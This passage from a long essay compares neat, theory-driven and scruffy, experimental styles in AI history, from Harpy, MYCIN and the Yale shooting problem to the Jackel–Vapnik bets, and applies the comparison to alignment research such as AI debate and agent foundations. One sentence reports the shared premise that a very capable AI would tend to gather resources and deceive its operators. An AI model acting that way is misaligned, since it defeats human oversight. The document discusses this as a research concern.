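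Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and others published a possible answer in 2025. In their form of debate, one AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other assigns each a probability, so it no longer has to identify the wrong step. The first AI then challenges one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the argument continues from there. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

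That condition excludes many arguments. If an argument has a thousand steps that must all hold, it has only about a 37% chance of holding even if each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right.

Experiments with language models used simpler rules than these. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without help to 88%, and that of AI judges from 48% to 76%. A larger study at Google DeepMind that year found that debate helped when the judge lacked information, but gave mixed results when the judge had all the information and was less capable than the debaters. The second situation is more like supervising a very capable AI, so the most encouraging results come from the less relevant situation.

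Ngo is also sceptical of the theory. In *What just happened?* he says he has not evaluated Irving's mathematical work on debate, but he has seen nothing in it that looks like a significant insight, except perhaps cross-examination. He also complains that hardly anyone went on from human feedback to methods like debate. His account shows how a project that combines theory and engineering can split, since in it the two separated almost at once. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled work of this kind, and neither went very far.

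### Agent foundations for neural networks

*What just happened?* suggests another way to combine the camps. Ngo wants to use agent foundations to align neural networks that companies build by ordinary means. He thinks Christiano's 2016 argument hid this possibility by treating "build the AI" and "align the AI" as separate steps. The name "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion, because people can also read "prosaic" as describing the alignment methods. In practice, developers would apply those methods throughout development, and the methods could rest on a deep theory of intelligence even if the rest of the process did not.

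The idea answers a common complaint about agent foundations, that its theorists were preparing for a kind of AI that nobody is building. But Ngo does not describe a method. To use the 2015 theorems on corrigibility, for example, someone would first have to find out whether a language model has anything like a utility function and, if so, where.

Theorists disagree about whether to study a neural network's parts. In one forum discussion, a critic of most alignment research compared doing so to learning arithmetic by studying the transistors in a calculator. The transistors determine every answer, but arithmetic is much easier to understand in terms of numbers. Another researcher replied that people who understand only the higher level could miss ways for a capable AI to exploit the lower one. The critic answered that understanding the lower level would not stop a hostile AI either, and that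 people should learn enough about minds to build one that does not want to do harm. Ngo's proposal seems to need both levels, because engineers cannot apply a theory of goals unless they can recognise goals in a network.

### Dividing money and people

The main objection to "both" is that it does not help anyone decide what to do next. A funder with one grant to give, or a student choosing a topic, has to pick something. If very capable AI is only a few years away, the order of work matters too.

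Earlier AI researchers had the same difficulty. In 1983, the year of Nilsson's address, his successor as president, McCarthy, complained in his *First AAAI presidential message* that the field did too little basic research relative to applied research, judging by the ratio in older sciences. Seven years later, as Cohen reports, Ronald Brachman warned the 1990 conference that theory in his own specialty, knowledge representation, had grown at the expense of experiments, and that "the pendulum may have swung too far". Basic and applied research are not quite the same as neat and scruffy work, and Brachman was discussing only part of the field, but neither man had a way to calculate the right balance.

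The best reply is that funders don't need to know the ideal balance, only to have an idea of where one more person would help most. In the same forum discussion, a theorist accepted that prosaic alignment research is valuable but argued that, because so many people now do it, another researcher would contribute more by working on theory. Dewey had reasoned the same way about funding MIRI.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 900 experimenters and 100 theorists, and that each doubling of a group adds the same amount of progress. One more theorist then increases the size of their group by nine times the percentage that one more experimenter would, so adding a theorist is better as long as theory is more than one-ninth as promising as experiments. If there is a deadline, how promising each approach is also depends on its chance of producing something useful in time. If that chance is 10%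 for theory and 50% for experiments, theory is one-fifth as promising, and adding a theorist is still better. If theory's chance is only 5%, it is one-tenth as promising, and adding an experimenter is slightly better.

The reply turns a vague slogan into a question with an answer, but the answer depends on small probabilities that nobody can measure. The reply also assumes that people choose where to work based on what the field lacks. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, a member of a group that studies agents made up of other agents gives a less encouraging example. In early 2023, the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable but chose to work on theory instead. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money.

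Projects that combine theory and experiment reduce the problem, since their members can ask what is currently holding up the work. When people debating physics questions exposed a gap in the theory of debate, the next task was mathematical. Now that a new set of rules has a proof, a reasonable next task is to find out how many real arguments meet the proof's condition. A team can order its work sensibly this way even under a deadline, though a funder still has to choose between teams.

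## Which style made progress in AI

The record of the older dispute is mixed, though people who cite it as a precedent often have a winner in mind. Neats can point to the statistical methods that spread through AI in the 1980s and 1990s, and scruffies can point to the neural networks that followed. Researchers tried rival methods on similar problems in speech recognition, medical diagnosis, common-sense reasoning and neural networks, and there is some evidence of how each did.

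### Speech recognition

In 1971 a study group chaired by the AI researcher Allen Newell set goals for a speech-understanding programme at ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. A system had to accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers, handle a 1,000-word vocabulary and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the group had five years and $15 million.

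Newell's group expected a machine to need many kinds of knowledge, from the sounds of English to the meaning of sentences. Hearsay-II, built at Carnegie Mellon University, gave each kind its own program. One program proposed words, and another extended phrases according to the grammar. The programs posted guesses on a shared "blackboard" and rated how credible each guess was. A scheduler gave computing time to the most promising ones. Specialists could write these programs separately, in whatever style suited them, and add or remove one without redesigning the rest.

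Harpy, which the graduate student Bruce Lowerre developed at the same university, put most of its knowledge into one network before anyone spoke. A compiler started with the grammar, replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations, and adjusted the sounds where words met. The network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Every path through it was a sentence the grammar allowed. Harpy worked through the sound from start to finish and kept only the paths whose scores were close to the best so far. This method, called beam search, typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

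*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, gives the final 1976 results for four systems, including HWIM, from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and SDC, from the System Development Corporation. The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next.

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Branching factor | Test sentences | Million instructions per second of speech |
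|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 33 | 184 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% and 26% | 33 and 46 | 22 | 85 |
| HWIM | 56% | 196 | 124 | 500 |
| SDC | 76% | 105 | 54 | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the goals. It can be compared fairly directly with Hearsay-II, because both ran on the same task and test data. Erman and his co-authors, who had worked on Hearsay-II, thought Harpy won for three reasons, only the first of which was its basic design. It was efficient enough to keep considering doubtful paths for longer, so it rarely discarded the right one. It also had better rules for how neighbouring words blend, which Hearsay-II could have borrowed, and its builders had debugged and tuned it much more.

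HWIM had the most principled search. It combined evidence using Bayes' theorem, and its builders could prove that, under one of its strategies, the first complete sentence it found would be the highest-rated one it could find. It still misunderstood more than half of its test sentences. Its task was much harder than Harpy's, so this result doesn't show that the proof was useless. But the proof guaranteed only the highest rating, and the highest-rated sentence can be wrong if the ratings are poor. Erman and colleagues add that the extra searching needed for such a guarantee may outweigh the benefit of fewer errors.

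The branching factor can also make a task look harder than it is. Suppose a grammar allows one next word at half of its positions and 65 at the other half. The average is 33, although half the time there is nothing to decide. Researchers at IBM preferred a measure called perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the uncertainty in bits. If the 65 words are equally likely, the perplexity per word is the square root of 65, or about 8.

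Frederick Jelinek, who led the IBM group, was critical of the ARPA tests. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he puts the perplexity of the ARPA grammar at 2, compared with 7 for IBM's first task. The figure of 2 may not apply to Harpy, however, because his sample sentences are about naval ships and Harpy's were requests for documents.

Harpy is also hard to classify as neat or scruffy. It descended partly from James Baker's Dragon, which treated speech as a hidden Markov process. In such a model, a speaker moves through a series of unobserved states, each with a certain probability of leading to each other state and of producing each sound. Dragon searched all the possible paths through these states for the most probable one. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), compares the design choices in Dragon and an earlier version of Hearsay. For Harpy, he kept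 Dragon's network, dropped its transition probabilities and added several shortcuts. Harpy therefore took its basic structure from a formal model, but owed much of its speed to shortcuts that Lowerre chose by measuring performance.

Participants have since classified the systems in different ways. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) groups Harpy with Dragon as systems built on "a single, relatively simple modeling principle". Jelinek groups Harpy with the systems based on templates and handwritten rules, and he considers Dragon clearly the best of all the systems. None of these participants is neutral, since Baker built Dragon, Raj Reddy led the Carnegie Mellon group, and Jelinek's group used hidden Markov models and later hired Baker.

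IBM's approach did become the standard one. Jelinek's group treated recognition as decoding a message that had passed through a noisy channel. If *A* is the sound and *W* is a string of words, the system chooses:

```
the W that maximises  P(A | W) × P(W)
```

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say them. For example, "wreck a nice beach" might fit a recording slightly better than "recognise speech", but the system will choose "recognise speech" if people say it a hundred times as often.

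The formula didn't tell the group how to calculate P(*W*) for ordinary English. One of its linguists promised to "just make a little grammar", but never did. The group instead counted how often each word followed each pair of words in a large collection of text. Many perfectly good sequences of three words never appeared there, so it mixed in the frequencies of shorter sequences:

```
P(word | previous two) = 0.6 × (frequency after those two words)
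                       + 0.3 × (frequency after the last word)
                       + 0.1 × (overall frequency)
```

The weights here are invented, whereas IBM chose its weights to fit data. If the three frequencies are 0, 2% and 0.1%, the estimate is 0.61%, so the system can still recognise a sequence that never appeared in its training data.

Huang and colleagues recall that linguists knew no model of this type could represent a natural language, and that AI experts doubted anything so simple could capture higher-level knowledge. Even Jelinek and his colleagues were "sure" that a proper grammatical approach would do better, but their attempt to predict the next word from parts of speech failed. They used probability theory to work out which two quantities to estimate and how to combine them, but they estimated one of the two by a crude method that they kept because it worked.

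Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*, a tutorial from around 1990, described a progression from heuristic algorithms to detailed statistical methods with a rigorous mathematical basis. Paul's *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* reported that a system of this kind at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory performed better than any other program then available. But Lippmann's *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997) found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even when the speech was read aloud and clearly recorded.

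### Medical diagnosis

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred rules. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which expressed how strongly some evidence counted for or against a conclusion. Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan invented these factors because a full probabilistic treatment seemed to need far more numbers than doctors could supply. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them like this:

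```
combined factor = x + y − xy
```

Two factors of 0.5 therefore gave 0.75.

One of the scruffy style's best results came from MYCIN, a program that recommended medical treatments. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing who or what had proposed them. They found 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists on Stanford's faculty. Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely, however.

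In 1986 David Heckerman published an analysis of what the certainty factors would have to mean for MYCIN's rule to agree with probability theory. He used the likelihood ratio, λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For evidence in favour of a conclusion, he translated λ into a certainty factor:

```
certainty factor = 1 − 1/λ
x + y − xy  =  1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)  =  1 − 1/(λ₁ × λ₂)
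```

The second line shows that MYCIN's rule multiplies the likelihood ratios. A certainty factor of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2, so two such factors give a ratio of 4, or a certainty factor of 0.75. But multiplication is only correct if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among cases where the conclusion is true and among cases where it is false. The rule assumes this independence, although the assumption isn't visible in the formula.

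If a patient has a 10% chance of an infection and a laboratory result has a likelihood ratio of 2, the chance should rise to about 18%. Counting a doctor's note that repeats the result as a second piece of evidence raises the ratio to 4 and the chance to about 31%, even though nobody has learned anything new. A careful programmer could combine related findings into a single rule, but nothing in the method showed where this was necessary.

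Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl did most to develop in the 1980s, make such assumptions visible. A designer draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and gives every variable a table of probabilities that depends only on its direct causes. In the example above, the arrow to the doctor's note would come from the laboratory result, so the note would add no information once the result was known. The network also reduces the number of probabilities the designer must supply. Twenty yes-or-no variables require more than a million if any variable may depend on any other, but at most 160 if each has no more than three direct causes. This largely answered the objection that had led Shortliffe and Buchanan to give up on probability.

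Heckerman then compared several methods in Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists distinguish more than sixty diseases of the lymph nodes. In 1988 he tried it with a simple use of Bayes' theorem, with the method his analysis had shown to be equivalent to certainty factors, and with a method based on a rival theory of evidence. The simple Bayesian version diagnosed best, even though it too assumed that findings were independent when many were not. In 1992 Heckerman and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani compared this version with a Bayesian network that represented the dependencies. The network was accurate enough to justify the extra work of building it, and did at least as well as the expert whose knowledge it contained.

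Pathfinder is good evidence for the neat style because the method of reasoning changed while the task and the source of knowledge stayed the same. The evidence is limited, though, because the expert who supplied the knowledge was also the main judge of the results. MYCIN's flaw also mattered less for choosing antibiotics than it would for a pathologist who has to pick one disease out of sixty. MYCIN's developers found that rounding the certainty factors to a much coarser scale rarely changed the recommended treatment, probably because one antibiotic often covers several possible infections.

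The order of events, with a useful scruffy program first and a better theory later, fits Nilsson's division of labour.

### Logic for common sense

McCarthy and his followers spent decades trying to express common sense in logic. One obstacle was the frame problem, which is how to state that an action leaves most things unchanged without listing them all. McCarthy's answer was circumscription, which treats facts as persisting unless there is an exception and rules out interpretations with needless exceptions.

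In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, of Yale University, published a small story that this technique gets wrong. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a man called Fred. In words, the premises are:

```
1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting it kills Fred.
   This is an exception to Fred's staying alive.
4. A fact that holds before an action holds after it,
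   unless there is an exception.
```

Everyone who reads the story concludes that Fred dies. But two interpretations satisfy the premises:

| After this action | Intended interpretation | Unintended interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive |
| Wait | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun no longer loaded (exception), Fred alive |
| Shoot | Fred dead (exception) | Fred alive |

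Each version requires exactly one exception. In the unintended version, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, so the third premise never applies and Fred survives. The logic therefore supports only the conclusion that Fred dies or the gun becomes unloaded. Hanks and McDermott showed that two other leading logics for this kind of reasoning had the same problem, including one that McDermott had helped to invent.

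The deduction was valid, but it relied on the mistaken idea that common sense minimises exceptions, when people actually expect a change to have a cause. Hanks and McDermott found the fault by examining a few lines of logic, much as Bar-Hillel had done with the advice taker. Because the logic was precise, the failure was easy to demonstrate, but repairing it was not easy.

One early repair was to prefer interpretations in which exceptions happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, because the shot comes after the wait. Henry Kautz pointed out that it fails when someone parks a car, leaves it for two nights and finds it gone. The rule implies that the car was stolen at the last possible moment, although it could have been stolen on either night.

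A more durable solution, which Raymond Reiter published in 1991, lists everything that can change each fact. For the gun it might look like this:

```
the gun is loaded after an action  if and only if
    the action was loading it,
    or it was loaded before and the action was neither unloading nor shooting
```

Waiting does not appear in the rule, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. The solution works as long as someone can write a complete list. That is easy for one gun in a story, but very hard for everyday life, where a gun may also jam or a child may take the bullets.

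McDermott had been a leading supporter of the logical programme, but in *A Critique of Pure Reason*, also published in 1987, he explained why he had given up on it. Its supporters had hoped to first write down what people know and then decide how a program would use it. He argued that this plan made sense only if a large share of thinking was deduction, and he no longer believed that. He also thought that axioms without a program gave researchers too little to test. But he hadn't simply joined the scruffies. In 1976 he had mocked their habits, complaining that programmers would give a routine a name like "UNDERSTAND" and take the name as evidence of what it did.

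Logic has done well in narrower jobs where people can list the relevant facts, such as scheduling and software verification. It has a poor record as a route to general common sense, and the scripts that Schank's group wrote by hand have done no better. Today's language models can answer questions about both Fred and the restaurant, and they learned to from large amounts of text, without anyone writing down the axioms or the scripts.

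### Two bets about neural networks

In the early 1990s, a group at Bell Labs run by Larry Jackel worked on both neural networks and one of their most successful rivals. Its members included Yann LeCun, who built networks that read handwritten digits, and Vladimir Vapnik, who had developed a mathematical theory of learning in the Soviet Union. Vapnik illustrated his theory with zip code recognition in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*.

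Vapnik's theory puts a limit on how much worse a system can do on new cases than on its training examples. One version, which holds with probability of at least 1 − δ, is:

```
error on new cases ≤ training error + √( [h × (ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n )
```

Here *n* is the number of examples, and *h*, a measure of the method's flexibility, is the largest number of examples that the method can sort into two classes in every possible way. With 60,000 examples, an *h* of 1,000 and a δ of 5%, the limit is 31 percentage points above the training error. If *h* is also 60,000, the limit is 130 points above the training error, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. A large network can easily be this flexible.

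The theory favoured methods that limit flexibility. The best known is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Guyon (2016) recalls in *Data Mining History* that her part in its development began in 1989, when she compared neural networks with kernel methods, an older family of techniques. In her account, the real invention came when her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to implement one of Vapnik's algorithms. The support vector machine thus came from both existing theory and a programmer's decision to try it, and it became a standard tool for the next fifteen years.

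In March 1995 Jackel and Vapnik made two bets, each for a fancy dinner, with LeCun as a witness. Jackel bet that by March 2000 people would understand quantitatively, with clear conditions and bounds, why big neural networks trained on large databases work fairly well. Vapnik bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995.

Both men lost. Theorists had no such understanding by 2000 and were still looking for it long afterwards. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, so they were flexible enough to memorise nonsense. Yet networks of the same design did well on new pictures when trained with real labels. A limit that depends only on flexibility cannot explain the difference.

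Vapnik lost the bet because LeCun and others were still using much the same networks in 2005. These networks then became far more important than they had been when he made it. In 2012 a much larger network with the same basic design as LeCun's won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. It was trained on 1.2 million pictures using two graphics processors.

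Jackel was too optimistic about theory, even though he ran a laboratory that built things. Vapnik, the theorist, was right to doubt that an explanation would come soon, but wrong to expect people to give up an unexplained method. The bets therefore don't divide the two men into a neat who trusted theory and a scruffy who didn't.

LeCun later argued that researchers abandoned neural networks after 1995, even though they worked, because researchers preferred methods with guarantees and nobody could prove that training a network would find a good solution. Marvin Minsky, who had worked with the theorist David Marr on vision, made a similar complaint about research in that field. In *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, Burfoot (2011) quotes Minsky as saying "We've lost twenty years" about Marr's approach.

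*The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture in Geoffrey Hinton's online course, offers another explanation. Backpropagation is the usual method for working out how to adjust each parameter in a network. According to the lecture, researchers abandoned it in the 1990s because computers were too slow and data sets too small. If so, neural networks might have made little progress in those years even without any prejudice in favour of theory. Both causes may have played a part, since researchers who still believed in the networks might have gathered larger data sets sooner. But data and processors played a large role in 2012, which suggests that slow computers and small data sets had been a real obstacle.

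### The alchemy dispute

The dispute became public again in December 2017, at the main conference on neural networks. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received the Test of Time award for an earlier paper, and in the acceptance speech Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. He said that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, dyes and glass-making, but had also believed they could turn other metals into gold. He thought that methods like theirs were tolerable for photo-sharing software, but worrying for software used in medicine or public debate.

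One of Rahimi's examples was a team whose error rate jumped from less than 25% to almost 100% because someone elsewhere had changed how the software rounded numbers. Another was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors had said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of signals each layer receives. Rahimi objected that there was little evidence for this. He wanted simple experiments and theorems to explain such techniques, but did not ask people to stop using them.

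In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise after the rescaling, so that the signals shifted more than in an ordinary network. The networks still trained about as well as with batch normalisation alone, so the accepted explanation was probably wrong. Rahimi had been right that builders did not understand the technique, but they had been right to keep using it because it was useful.

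Complaints about too much theory are just as old. Breiman (1995), a statistician who had started as a probability theorist, wrote that he had spent forty years in "a field plagued with theory". He thought universities glamorized mathematical models no matter how irrelevant, and that statisticians partly envied the real sciences.

LeCun rejected the comparison with alchemy and called deep learning engineering. In the history of technology, he argued, artefacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". His explanation was that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. His five examples support him unevenly:

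| Artefact | Theory that LeCun says came later | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and telescope | Optics | Spectacle-makers had the telescope by 1608. Kepler explained it in 1611 and designed a better one. |
| Steam engine | Thermodynamics | Newcomen's engine of 1712 came more than a century earlier, though it relied on discoveries about air pressure. |
| Aeroplane | Aerodynamics | The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before a full theory of lift but after careful wind-tunnel measurements. |
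| Radio and data communication | Information theory | Information theory dates from 1948, but Maxwell's theory predicted radio waves before Hertz produced them in the 1880s. |
| Computer | Computer science | Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. |

The steam engine is his best case. Radio and the computer support him only if one chooses a later theory and ignores the earlier one. He also left out clear counterexamples. Einstein described the process behind the laser in 1917, and nobody built one until 1960. Physicists worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction before they built a reactor.

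AI has its own counterexamples. Leonard Baum and colleagues set out the mathematics of hidden Markov models in papers from 1966 to 1970, several years before Baker and Jelinek applied it to speech. The papers are listed in the references of *The Hidden Markov Model*, an article on the engineering history wiki ETHW. The support vector machine also came after much of its theory. LeCun is right that engineers need not wait for a theory, but his history doesn't show that theory usually arrives too late to help them build things.

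### Keeping score

The textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig contains the best-known verdicts on the neats and scruffies. An early edition describes a "sea change" towards building on existing theories, and a note adds that some people had called this a victory of the neats. Some accounts cite the note from the second edition, from 2003, while at least one quotes it, with a page number, from the first edition of 1995. The note may have appeared in both.

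Russell and Norvig were reporting a description others had used. They added that both approaches were important, and wondered whether "a new scruffy idea" would disrupt the field's new stability. By the fourth edition, in 2020, they had replaced this note with one suggesting that the emphasis on deep learning "may represent a resurgence of the scruffies". Both notes are cautious, though they are often quoted as if one side had won and then lost.

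Their main example of the change towards rigour was speech recognition, where hidden Markov models had replaced methods they called ad hoc and fragile. Deep learning later transformed the field. Huang and colleagues explain that researchers at first used neural networks to replace only the part of the existing systems that matched sounds to states, and kept the hidden Markov models around it. It would be odd to count the earlier systems as purely neat and these hybrids as purely scruffy.

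Which style gets credit for progress depends on how the two are defined. Harpy, the IBM systems and even deep learning, in which one general procedure trains the whole network, count as neat successes if "neat" means using a single mathematical framework, and as scruffy successes if "scruffy" means working by trial and error. The older meaning of "scruffy" also included writing many separate pieces of knowledge by hand, as the builders of SAM and MYCIN did. By that definition, deep learning is a defeat for the scruffies, because it replaced most of that handwork.

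Hindsight makes the winners look more obvious than they were. Harpy's success in 1976 did not prove that a single network was the best design for harder tasks. Erman and colleagues expected that more complex kinds of knowledge would be difficult to add to Harpy, and researchers soon applied their blackboard design to other problems, such as interpreting images and analysing the structure of proteins. In 2005, many researchers would have said that Vapnik lost his bet only on a technicality, since support vector machines were then more fashionable than neural networks. By 2012, the bet looked like a serious misjudgement. Which style seems to have made more progress depends on when one judges, and there is no reason to think that 2026 is the right time.

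Computing power also complicates the comparison, because it grew throughout the period and helped some methods more than others. Harpy's builders could run a network of 15,000 nodes, but a much larger one would have been impractical on their machines. IBM's word counts became more useful as text collections grew, and large neural networks needed both more data and faster processors, but a faster computer does little to help someone decide which axioms describe everyday life. The winning methods may therefore have been those that could use the extra computing power, whether their inventors were neat or scruffy. To separate the effect of style from that of computing power, researchers would have to give the losing methods the same computing power, data and years of tuning as the winners, but they rarely do this for abandoned methods.

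## Whether intelligence has a compact theory

The researchers who tried to write down how thinking works may have lost to neural networks because they had too little computing power or chose bad axioms. They may also have been looking for a compact theory of intelligence when none exists. Such a theory would be a short set of principles that explains how capable minds reason, much as Newton's laws explain the motion of planets and cannonballs. Theorists in alignment tend to think one is likely enough to be worth looking for, but many experimenters doubt it.

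### Taylor's account of the disagreement

In 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, listed the intuitions behind MIRI's disagreement with Paul Christiano. She called an AI "messy" if its developers find it by search, such as gradually adjusting a neural network, and "principled" if they build it from a theory resembling Bayesian probability. MIRI wanted to develop principled AI, while Christiano wanted to align messy AI.

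The two agreed that a highly intelligent system could have silly goals, that it would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators, and that fixing one failure would usually lead to another.

One of MIRI's intuitions was that simple principles can underlie what looks like a mess. Taylor's example was minimax, the backwards search that Shannon described for chess. Someone could in principle have discovered it by noticing that a player thinks, "If I move here, she will move there." A program that runs minimax picks its move for a reason a person can follow. MIRI hoped to find similar algorithms for the rest of thinking, so that people would know why an AI did what it did.

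Training a network can hide a problem of this kind without solving it. A network might learn to guess which mathematical claims are true, but its developers would still not know what makes such a guess reasonable. Logical induction tries to define that.

Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy, perhaps as hard to formalise as biology. Evolution gives biology some large-scale order, but nobody can derive the structure of the liver from a few simple rules. Learned rules also seemed to have worked better than hand-written ones in the history of AI.

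His approach did not depend on being right about this. According to Taylor, he believed that almost every technical problem is either solvable or impossible for a good reason. He therefore looked for ways to turn any messy AI into an equally capable aligned one, and for fundamental reasons why this could not be done. Wei Dai, who was more pessimistic than either side, doubted that the search would find a clear obstacle. He thought efficient aligned AIs were almost certainly possible but would take far more time and money to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons that no theorem would capture.

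Taylor argued that nobody can easily score the answers to some tasks, and she drew the line at about two weeks of work. Yet astronomers make sound judgements about galaxies that nobody will ever visit, so some simple rules of reasoning seem to work far beyond the cases where people can check them. An AI trained only on tasks with scores might learn those rules, or it might learn others that earn the same scores. Taylor thought this intuition was particularly important, and Christiano mostly accepted it and favoured theoretical work on it. Someone who expects most of a mind to be messy can therefore still want a compact theory of how it generalises.

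### Kludges and DNA

Marvin Minsky made a bolder case that intelligence is messy. He called the brain's improvised parts "kludges" and cited as evidence the index of any large neuroscience textbook, which lists hundreds of brain parts that do different things. He asked why the brain would need so many if a few principles were enough.

Two writers on the history of the neats and scruffies thought Minsky had assumed his conclusion. They answered that the whole human body is a messy product of evolution, yet biologists still discovered the structure of DNA, a unifying principle of all life. A long list of parts is weak evidence against a compact theory, because a short rule can generate enormous variety. For example, cells make the proteins in hair, muscle and blood by reading genes three letters at a time, using a table with only 64 entries.

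But a biologist who has memorized that table still cannot predict an animal's behavior from its genome. The code explains how organisms store and use instructions, but biologists have to discover most of the details separately. Its closest counterpart in AI may be the rule for training a network, which developers already know. A mind could therefore have a compact principle at one level and still be a kludge at the level that matters most for alignment, where it forms and pursues goals.

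### Realism about rationality

In September 2018 Richard Ngo called the theorists' outlook "realism about rationality". He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the organism's whole body, genes and environment. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum. Ngo thought it was more like fitness, a view closely tied to his doubts about agent foundations.

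Ngo illustrated the difference with a conversation about morality. He had told a friend that people could accept some contradictions in their moral preferences. The friend replied that this was like adopting the intuition that 51 is prime as an axiom (51 is 3 times 17). The friend thought that if Ngo's mind were made much larger, such a contradiction would break it. Ngo thought moral preferences were more like tastes in food, and that even a much smarter agent might be a loose collection of modules, as people are.

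One reader defended realism with a story about early astronomy. One group insists that planets must move in circles because the circle is the simplest shape, while another says that nature is too complicated for simple rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors eventually find the right curve. Ngo answered that the story would go differently if the groups were studying what makes people happy or what makes new companies succeed. The first group might then spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions, while the second learned from experience. The reader and Ngo each chose a subject that suited their own conclusion, so the exchange mostly shows that the history of other sciences cannot decide the matter.

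Abram Demski of MIRI answered that his case for theory did not depend on realism about rationality. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but he still wanted a theory of it. He argued that if biologists had no theory of evolution, they should want to invent one, because it would explain the similarities among so many animals.

Another researcher replied that people cannot build much on a theory of that sort. A programmer can write "x + y" without thinking about circuits because addition almost always works, and this reliability lets engineers stack many layers of software. A less exact theory is useful mainly for things it describes directly, as when evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. Each layer built on such a theory adds doubt, so five layers that each have an independent 80% chance of holding have only a 33% chance of all holding.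 The researcher saw at least two steps between MIRI's theories and a finished AI, because the theories would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce the AI.

Demski agreed that they differed over whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on in this way. A third participant pointed out that engineers sometimes build reliable things from unreliable parts. A computer can keep working after some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for failures. To do the same with a theory of rationality, engineers would need a rough idea of how large its errors were, which nobody has supplied.

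There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the best reasoning is simple. In the same discussion, a sceptic remarked that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, and gave the example of multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method splits each table into four blocks and does eight smaller multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a less obvious way to do it with seven. If a program repeats the trick on ever smaller blocks, the savings add up. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, the counts are:

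```
schoolbook method:   8^10  =  1,073,741,824 multiplications
Strassen's method:   7^10  =    282,475,249 multiplications
```

Later methods are even faster for large enough tables, but much more complicated. Intelligence might be similar, with a simple version that works slowly and better versions that are harder and harder to describe.

A theorist replied that people would still understand matrix multiplication even if the series of better methods never ended, because they could prove that it never ends and state how much speed each increase in complexity adds. She had in mind a theory of intelligence that resembles complexity theory, which rarely supplies the best program for a task but shows what kinds of guarantee a programmer can hope for. This aim is more plausible than a formula for thought, but also more modest, because knowing a limit on what any reasoner can do helps little in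 predicting what a particular trained network will do.

Ngo later narrowed his claim. He said he had conflated two questions, and the one he cared about was whether "perfect rationality" makes sense as a limit that ever more intelligent systems approach. "Perfect fitness" does not make sense as a limit, since nobody can say what it would mean for an organism to be perfectly fit in every environment. Demski answered that much of MIRI's work, including logical induction, was about reasoners with limited resources. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, explains that its title includes "something like" because people disagree even about what the disagreement is.

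Altair (2025) resumed the argument in *Agent foundations*, which compares the field to early computer science. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better, much as Turing worked out the theory of computation without running experiments. A critic replied that computation may be almost unique in how neatly people can formalise it, and quoted Soares, who expects the first minds that people build to be "a pile of complex, messily interconnected kludges". The critic asked why a theory that explains nothing about people or present AIs would apply to those minds. Altair answered that he wanted a theory with testable predictions about current systems but, after more than three years, did not have one to test.

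Ngo said in the discussion of Altair's essay that he had changed his position dramatically and now held a view very close to the realism he had criticised. He even thought researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave no new evidence there, so his change of mind mainly shows that a well-informed person can find either view convincing.

### A scruffy unit that computes Bayes's rule

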